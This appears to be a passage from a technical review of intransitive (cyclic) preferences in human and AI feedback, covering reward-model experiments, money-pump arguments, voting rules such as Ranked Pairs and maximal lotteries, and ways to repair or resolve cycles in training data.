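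The human figure comes from votes in the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about how self-driving cars should act. One ranking, with 59% of the weight, places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, roughly reverses this order and favors doctors and executives. A third, with the remaining 15%, resembles neither.

This is good evidence that a single average hides real disagreement, but the 2.57 does not measure how often cycles occur. The researchers report neither a count of cycles in the human votes nor a test of whether a single ranking could explain those votes. Because they pooled the votes, the three rankings could come from different people or from the same people at different times.

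To check that the mixture was not just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices in those pairs. The mixture usually matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry ranking, with or without random choices added. It helped most on half-lives and the moral dilemmas. On jokes and city populations, it helped little or not at all. The researchers attribute this to those data having nearly one ranking, but they found more than one ranking for five of the seven models on jokes and for at least four on populations, so finding several rankings didn't reliably mean better predictions.

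Gemma 4 31B's moral choices are also difficult to explain as a mixture of rankings. The mixture model fitted to them had only one ranking, yet the choices still failed the test for a single ranking. Something else must be responsible, such as noise that varies from pair to pair or a weakness in the test. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise can look like several rankings. They also didn't compare the mixture with a model that represents cycles directly, so their results don't show which predicts choices better.

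A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in population in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Denver is the 19th largest US city, so these rankings show confusion about a fact. An AI judge's inconsistent labels could likewise reflect gaps in knowledge, even when they look like a disagreement about what matters.

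### Does modelling cycles make better reward models?

Huang and colleagues first tested their hybrid model, which adds a cyclic part to an ordinary score, on cycles they built from UltraFeedback. This dataset rates replies on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They picked three of these criteria and three replies, A, B and C, so that A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another and C beat A on the third. They then added a fourth reply that beat the other three.

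The models learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75% as they learned which reply was best, which settled three of the six pairs and left them guessing on the rest. It then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle among the other three replies. The hybrid finished the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy than a general preference model with four numbers per reply. A general preference model with two numbers per reply failed to learn the cycle.

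This shows that the hybrid can learn a cycle when one exists, but not that people's preferences contain cycles, since the researchers created this one by changing the criterion from pair to pair. If the data had recorded the criterion, an ordinary score for each criterion would have been enough.

They then trained models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of several answers. The table shows average accuracy with two base models.

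| Preference model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model, 2 numbers per reply | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General preference model, 4 numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, score plus 2 numbers | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, score plus 4 numbers | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best hybrid beat the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. These gains are small compared with the other variation in the scores. Removing one of the hybrid's design features changed its average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points. With Llama, the highest score, 71.25%, came from a version without the limit on the length of the reply vectors.

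Huang and colleagues particularly emphasize questions with several equally good answers, which they call ties. The percentages they report for these questions are all multiples of 1/102. If the test has 102 such questions, the best hybrid got only two more right than Bradley-Terry with Gemma and one more with Llama. A tie is also not a cycle, and Bradley-Terry can represent a tie by giving equally good answers the same score.

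A more basic problem with using this benchmark as evidence for cycles is that it can be solved without them. Every question has one or more correct answers that should beat all the incorrect ones, so a model could get everything right by giving each answer a single, accurate enough score. Modelling cycles could still help indirectly if cycles in the training data would otherwise distort the scores. In that case, more capacity to model cycles should probably help too, but the hybrid did slightly worse with four numbers than with two.

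In an earlier example of the same problem, Ye and colleagues used the same base models and data to train a Bradley-Terry model and a model that reads both replies together.

| RewardBench category | Gemma-2B-it: Bradley-Terry | Gemma-2B-it: pairwise | Llama 3 8B: Bradley-Terry | Llama 3 8B: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0% | 96.0% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Hard chat | 40.8% | 40.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
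| Safety | 81.2% | 82.8% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Reasoning | 74.2% | 80.7% | 87.8% | 94.8% |

The pairwise model, which reads both replies, helped most with reasoning questions, which cover maths and coding. Cyclic preferences are least plausible there because an answer is usually right or wrong, so the gain more likely comes from errors being easier to spot when two solutions are side by side. The model made almost no difference on hard chat questions, where one might expect competing criteria to matter more.

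Ye and colleagues also point out that Bradley-Terry reward models typically predict only about 70% of human choices, and suggest that human preferences may be too complicated for the formula. But according to Pitis and colleagues, annotators agree with one another on only about 65% of comparisons, so we would expect low accuracy even if preferences contained no cycles.

The results look more impressive when the preference models are used to train chatbots. Huang and colleagues used each preference model to train a chatbot for three rounds, then measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. With preference models based on Gemma-2B-it, the final win rate was 40.9% for Bradley-Terry, 42.1% for the general preference model and 46.8% for the hybrid with its gradual training schedule. For a larger chatbot, the best length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark,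 was 52.2% with the hybrid and schedule, compared with 48.8% for Bradley-Terry and 38.4% before training.

The schedule makes these gains hard to interpret. In the first round, the chatbot in effect trains on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with doubled score differences. On AlpacaEval, the schedule accounted for 1.75 points of the smaller Gemma-based system's 44.75%. A fair comparison would also apply the larger scores to the plain Bradley-Terry model, but the main experiments don't. AI judges graded all the results. The main reason to train on cyclic preferences is to make a chatbot that is hard for every rival to beat, but both benchmarks compare each chatbot with a fixed opponent, so they can't test this.

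The benchmarks therefore support using richer preference models but give little evidence that these models do better because they can represent cycles. A stronger test would use human comparisons of all three pairs in many triples, then check whether the cyclic model's advantage is largest on the triples where people's choices repeatedly form a cycle.

### What one comparison per pair can't reveal

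Suppose people choose A over C, C over B and B over A, each two thirds of the time, and every person answers only one question. At least five explanations fit this data perfectly. The table shows what each predicts if the same person answers more questions.

| Source of the choices | Person changes their answer when asked again | Person's answers to all three pairs form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups, each with a fixed ranking | 0% | 0% |
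| Each person uses one criterion per session, chosen at random | 0% within a session, 44% between sessions | 0% within a session |
| Each person uses a new random criterion for every comparison | 44% | 33% |
| Everyone has the same cyclic preference and makes errors a third of the time | 44% | 33% |
| Everyone ranks A first, C second and B last, but misjudges A against B two thirds of the time and the other pairs one third | 44% | 33% |

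More answers from the same people would identify the three groups, and asking again in a later session would identify criteria that change between sessions. But the last three explanations make identical predictions. Recording which criterion each person used would identify the first of them, since people who used the same criterion would always agree. The other two differ only in whether choosing B over A is a mistake, and choices alone can't show whether it is.

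Real training data usually contain even less than this, because most pairs have only one label.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that when annotators are anonymous, their answers to a single question reveal only the share who chose each option. Suppose 70% choose A over B. This could mean that 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, or that everyone picks A 70% of the time. It could also mean that 40% prefer A and the other 60% have no preference, but split evenly because the form makes them choose. Collecting more anonymous answers would confirm the 70% without showing which explanation is correct.

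Asking the same people again separates stable disagreement from changeable answers. Saravanan and colleagues code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people's average answers. They prove that

τ = 2 × (disagreement between different people − disagreement of people with themselves)

When 70% of people choose A, two people picked at random disagree 42% of the time. If people also contradict themselves 42% of the time, τ is zero and there are no stable differences between them. If they never contradict themselves, τ is 0.84, the highest value possible for this split. The formula assumes that only a person's stable views connect their two answers. If people repeat their first answer because they remember it, the disagreement will look more persistent than it is.

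Letting people decline to choose shows how many had no preference, which repeated comparisons can't show. In the researchers' simulations, developers needed both kinds of data to tell reliably whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the answers or ask for more information. These results concern one pair at a time, so they can't show whether preferences across several pairs form a cycle.

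Raheja and Pochhi state that when annotators have different rankings and the data doesn't record who gave each answer, pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of preferences in the group. They state that doing so requires rankings of at least three replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary labels may not be enough when groups have systematically different preferences.

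Two groups can rank replies differently and still produce identical pairwise data. Suppose half of one group ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both groups. But everyone in the first group puts B in the middle and everyone in the second puts A there, so a developer looking for a compromise would need to choose a different reply for each group. Three replies have six possible rankings, so describing the share of people who hold each ranking takes five numbers, but pairwise data provide only three.

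Each kind of extra data resolves a different ambiguity:

| Extra data | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same question asked twice | Stable disagreement from changeable answers | Whether a stable answer is a preference or a repeated mistake |
| An option to decline or call a tie | Having no preference from preferring one reply | Why people with a preference disagree |
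| Annotator identities, with all three pairs from each person | A Condorcet cycle among consistent people from cycles within individuals | Whether a person's cycle is a preference, an error or a change of criterion |
| Rankings of three replies | Different mixtures of rankings with the same pairwise results | Whether individuals have cyclic preferences, since a ranking can't contain a cycle |
| Labels for the purpose and instructions | Weights that change with the situation from cycles within one situation | The effect of any purpose that nobody recorded |

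To measure cycles in individual annotators' preferences, developers would need each person to compare all three pairs among three replies to one prompt, for a stated purpose, and repeat the comparisons later. That takes six answers per person for each triple, which would be too expensive for a whole training set. Developers could do it for a small sample and collect single comparisons for the rest, as Saravanan and colleagues suggest for repeated questions.

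## What should a learner do with a cycle?

If careful measurement showed that someone's preferences formed a cycle, a learner would still have to decide whether to correct it as a mistake or respect it as a preference. Data about what people choose can't settle this, because the question is what they should choose. The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are always a mistake is that a trader could take money from anyone who has them and give nothing in return.

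### The money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates this with an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The academic takes the more prestigious post when the salaries differ by $500, but the better-paid one when they differ by $1,000. The academic therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

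The academic starts with contract A. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The academic prefers each new contract to the one before, so they accept all three swaps and end up with A again, $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the offers.

Refusing every paid swap is hard to defend. Someone who really prefers C to A should be willing to pay something to trade A for C, even if only a penny, and the dean can lower the price to that amount.

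Foresight works better, because an academic who knows about all three offers in advance can reason backwards. They would accept the last offer, paying to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave them with C and only $20 poorer. They prefer C, so they will refuse the second offer. They can safely accept the first, because it gets them C for $20, which they prefer to A.

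But the dean can get around this by changing the offers:

1. Pay $20 to keep A, and the offers end.
2. If the academic refuses, swap A for B for free.
3. If the academic refuses again, swap A for C for free.

At the third offer, the academic would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus $20. If the academic prefers A to B by more than $20, they pay the $20, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

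An earlier money pump that worked against people with foresight repeated any offer they refused. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that the reasoning behind it requires people to trust themselves to choose rationally later, even after they have chosen irrationally. The version above avoids this problem because the academic accepts the first offer and the dealing then ends.

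The academic could still decide in advance to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody could exploit such a person, but argues that rationality applies to each action separately and so doesn't require people to be this resolute. At the third offer, sticking to the plan would mean turning down C, which the academic prefers to A, when nothing else is at stake. Developers could program a software agent to stick to such a plan, but its choices would no longer follow its pairwise preferences.

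Another reply is that the preferences may not be cyclic. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. They might feel cowardly for staying at home only when the alternative is mountaineering. Staying at home then counts as two different outcomes, one better than Rome and one worse than mountaineering, so the preferences form a ranking.

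This is reasonable, but without a limit on how finely people can divide outcomes, it could explain away any cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes treating two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. A rational person could care about feeling like a coward, but not about the mere availability of another option. A learner that attributes cycles to changing situations needs a similar limit.

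The money-pump argument is a good reason not to build a shopping agent that trades repeatedly and follows a cyclic preference model one step at a time. It is less convincing as a criticism of people. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims only that cyclic preferences make exploitation possible, not that they are likely to do any harm, and *Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether being exploitable proves someone irrational. The argument also doesn't show which preference is wrong, since reversing any one of the three would stop the pump.

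The money-pump argument applies even less directly to a group. Suppose one person judges the chatbot replies by accuracy, another by brevity and a third by warmth, so that majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. The group starts with A, and for each switch, the two people who want it pay $10 each. After three switches the group is back at A, and each person has lost $20 because each was in two of the majorities.

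But each person has a consistent ranking and paid only for switches they wanted. The problem is that the group takes a new vote after every switch. It could fix this by agreeing to vote once, without anyone changing their preferences.

### Repairing the cycle

The most direct response is to remove or reverse comparisons until a ranking remains. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a voting rule called Ranked Pairs, which breaks a three-way cycle by dropping the majority preference with the smallest margin. In the Oakland school board election, Ranked Pairs would drop Manigo's 46-vote win over Hutchinson and rank Hutchinson first, Resnick second and Manigo third. Such repair works best in cases like this one, where the cycle would have disappeared if a handful of voters had changed their minds.

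In a balanced cycle of three options, no preference is weaker than the others, so the choice of which to drop is arbitrary. A learner could instead give all three options the same score. That would also stop the money pump, since nobody pays to swap equally good options, but it would discard three firm preferences rather than one.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to repair training data for AI judges. A large language model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared every pair of replies to each question twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. They then found groups of replies linked by cycles, ranked the replies in each group by number of wins, and kept only the comparisons that agreed with the ranking. This left about 80% of the data, which they used to train a smaller judge.

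Inconsistency, measured as the share of replies in a cycle, averaged 64.3% across five sets of questions for judges trained on all the data and 50.5% for judges trained on the filtered data. Removing a random 20% of the data instead made almost no difference, so the improvement came from choosing which comparisons to remove.

These percentages overstate the problem. If a judge ranks seven replies consistently except for preferring the last to the first, all seven count as part of a cycle. The measure also counts some patterns that involve ties, such as when a judge finds A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C, like the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar.

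The filter made the judges much more consistent, but their agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Filtering may still be worthwhile for an AI judge, because nobody has a reason to preserve its cycles. With human data, however, the same filter could delete the preferences of a minority or the choices people made for an unusual purpose.

### Combining the preferences with a voting rule

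If the cycle comes from disagreement between people, a learner can keep each person's preferences unchanged and choose a rule for combining them. Ordinary reward modelling already does this with the Borda count. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the Borda count with a maximal lottery by simulating five people who ranked three colours. Two preferred red, then green, then blue, and three preferred blue, then red, then green.

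As in their experiment with a Condorcet cycle, the researchers trained one chatbot with RLHF and another by self-play. When the data included only red and blue, both chatbots almost always answered blue, which the majority preferred. When the researchers added green, the RLHF chatbot almost always answered red instead, although nobody had changed their mind about red and blue. The self-play chatbot kept answering blue.

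The preferences follow the same pattern as in the clumsy-rewrite example, with green in place of the rewrite. The reversal looks like a clear failure if green is a poor option that someone happened to include. But red is nobody's last choice, while two of the five people like blue least, so a developer who wants a broadly acceptable answer might prefer red.

The table compares four rules. Copeland's rule ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes.

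| Rule | Respects unanimous preferences | Picks the Condorcet winner | Unaffected by near-copies | Result in a balanced three-way cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Yes | Not always | No | Three-way tie |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | Three-way tie |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | An arbitrary ranking |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each option a third of the time |

The first column assumes that the learner can give each reply any score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a more limited learner, which scores replies by adding up a fixed set of features with learned weights. They propose two requirements:

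- Pareto optimality: if everyone ranks A above B, the learned ranking does too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking the model can represent agrees with the majority on every pair, the model learns that ranking.

Ordinary training can violate both requirements, even when it finds the best possible weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a surprising case in which everyone chooses A over B, yet the model gives B the higher reward. This can happen because the same weights score every reply, so training may get one unanimous preference wrong to fit other comparisons better. Ge and colleagues found a rule based on Copeland's that meets both requirements. Later work, including *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), studies how to impose such requirements on learners trained by minimising a loss, as reward models are.

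The second requirement does not apply to cycles, because no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair in a cycle. A learner could therefore satisfy both requirements and still handle cycles badly.

Gölz and colleagues instead judge a method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Nash learning, which approximates a maximal lottery, has a distortion of about β/2 when β, the reliability of people's choices, is large, and no method can guarantee a lower distortion.

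More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because, when people nearly always choose the better reply, their choices reveal little about how much better it is. A learner needs to know that to maximise average utility. For RLHF, the distortion has no upper limit if developers don't draw the pairs for comparison independently from the same distribution. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a little information beyond the comparisons would allow a better guarantee.

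A maximal lottery ignores minorities whenever there is a Condorcet winner. It can also change a lot when the estimated win rates are slightly wrong. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, note that the lottery's win rates against its rivals still change only slightly. That is reassuring for a developer, but less so for a user who gets a different answer.

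### Keeping the criteria separate

Bhatia and colleagues also question maximal lotteries' assumption that people judge a mixture of two options by averaging their opinions of each. Suppose a self-driving car can follow policy A, which is comfortable, or policy B, which is fast, and 60% of people prefer A. Under the averaging assumption, a policy that uses each half the time should win only 45% of comparisons with A, because it ties when it follows A, which counts as half a win, and wins 40% of the time when it follows B. But in Bhatia and colleagues' example, a majority prefers the mixed policy to both A and B, because it does acceptably well on both comfort and speed.

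One approach is to ask people to compare options on each criterion separately. The developer sets a target, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and at least 40% on speed against any rival. A policy that meets the target is called a Blackwell winner, after the mathematician David Blackwell. If no policy can meet it, the Blackwell winner is the one whose worst result comes closest to the target.

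Suppose A beats B on comfort 70% of the time, and B beats A on speed 70% of the time. The table shows how often each policy would win.

| Policy | Comfort, against A | Speed, against A | Comfort, against B | Speed, against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Always B | 30% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Half A, half B | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Only the even mixture meets the 40% target, and no fixed weights would single it out. A wins if comfort counts for more than speed, B wins if speed counts for more, and every policy ties if they count equally. Bhatia and colleagues prove that Blackwell winners can reproduce the result of any fixed weights, but that some Blackwell winners can't be reproduced by any fixed weights. In their study of self-driving policies, people preferred the Blackwell winner overall to the policy that ranked best in the overall comparisons.

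This approach suits the three chatbot replies because people can rank them consistently on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and the cycle appears only when someone combines the criteria. However, someone still has to choose the criteria and the target, and a target of 40% on both is as much a value judgment as a set of weights. People also have to make more comparisons.

### Asking people to resolve it

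The person whose preferences form a cycle may be the best judge of whether it is a mistake. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a test of this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whose pay depended on their answers. Participants first saw general rules, including transitivity, and decided whether to let each rule make a later choice for them. Most (83%) accepted transitivity. Only 11% accepted the opposite rule, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A, so most people weren't just accepting whatever the researchers offered.

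Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Of the people who had accepted transitivity, 43% broke it at least once. The researchers then showed these people the rule next to the choices that broke it, and let them change either, both or neither. In 66% of the 41 violations, people changed their choices to fit the rule. In 5% they dropped the rule and kept their choices, and in 17% they changed nothing.

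In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for some people having contributed several violations. They found only two of the experiment's six rules for which people were reliably more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. One was transitivity. The other, which decoy effects violate, was that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice.

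When the second rule was tested again online, the 451 participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect replicated but was much smaller than in the original experiment. Nobody has yet repeated the transitivity test in the same way.

Bayle and colleagues also point out that two of the three transitivity tests included an option that was clearly better than the others, so the violations were probably careless. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people want to correct careless cycles, but much weaker evidence about cycles that arise because the options are hard to compare, where people may not think they have made a mistake.

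Showing people a rule may also change what they want, just as training annotators to follow one can. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have studied whether people see violations of such rules as mistakes, and that all of them involve some "education" or "preaching".

Still, asking the person has an advantage over automatic repair, because they can say which of the three choices was wrong. Ranked Pairs can only infer this from the margins, and one person's three answers have no margins.

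When someone's choices form a cycle, it is often better for the program to first ask what each reply was for. If they made the three choices in different situations and the program asked them to fix the cycle, they might give up a sensible preference. If they explained the purposes instead, they could keep all three preferences. The program should ask them to reconsider only if the cycle remains when they make all three comparisons for the same purpose.

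Asking takes time, and people can't always explain what they want. A chatbot that asked about the purpose of every request would soon become annoying, so it should save the question for cases where the best reply depends heavily on the answer. Nor can asking individuals to fix their choices resolve a Condorcet cycle, because each person's choices are already consistent.

### Matching the response to the cause

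Each account of cycles favours a different response.

| Account of the cycle | Response it favours | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking plus noise | Repeat the comparisons, then repair what remains | A mistake that people make every time will survive |
| Attribute-by-attribute comparison | Show people the cycle, or ask them to judge each option as a whole | The new format may change the preference instead of revealing it |
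| Mixture of rankings | Learn each person's ranking, or use a voting rule if everyone must get the same answer | Any voting rule will overrule some people |
| Weights that change with the situation | Ask about the purpose and keep a ranking for each one | Developers can explain away any cycle by inventing new situations |
| Pairwise preferences with no ranking behind them | Use a maximal lottery | The same question can get different answers |
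| Preferences formed during questioning | Ask in several ways and favour replies that do well in all of them | Several replies may do equally well, or none may |

Keeping the criteria separate is most useful in the second and fourth rows, where people may agree about how options compare on each criterion but disagree about how much each should count.

Developers often won't know which row applies to their case, so it makes sense to start by repeating questions and asking about purpose, which adds information, before considering repair, which removes it. A developer who deletes the weakest comparison in every cycle and later learns that people had different purposes in mind will need those comparisons back, so the original data is worth keeping.
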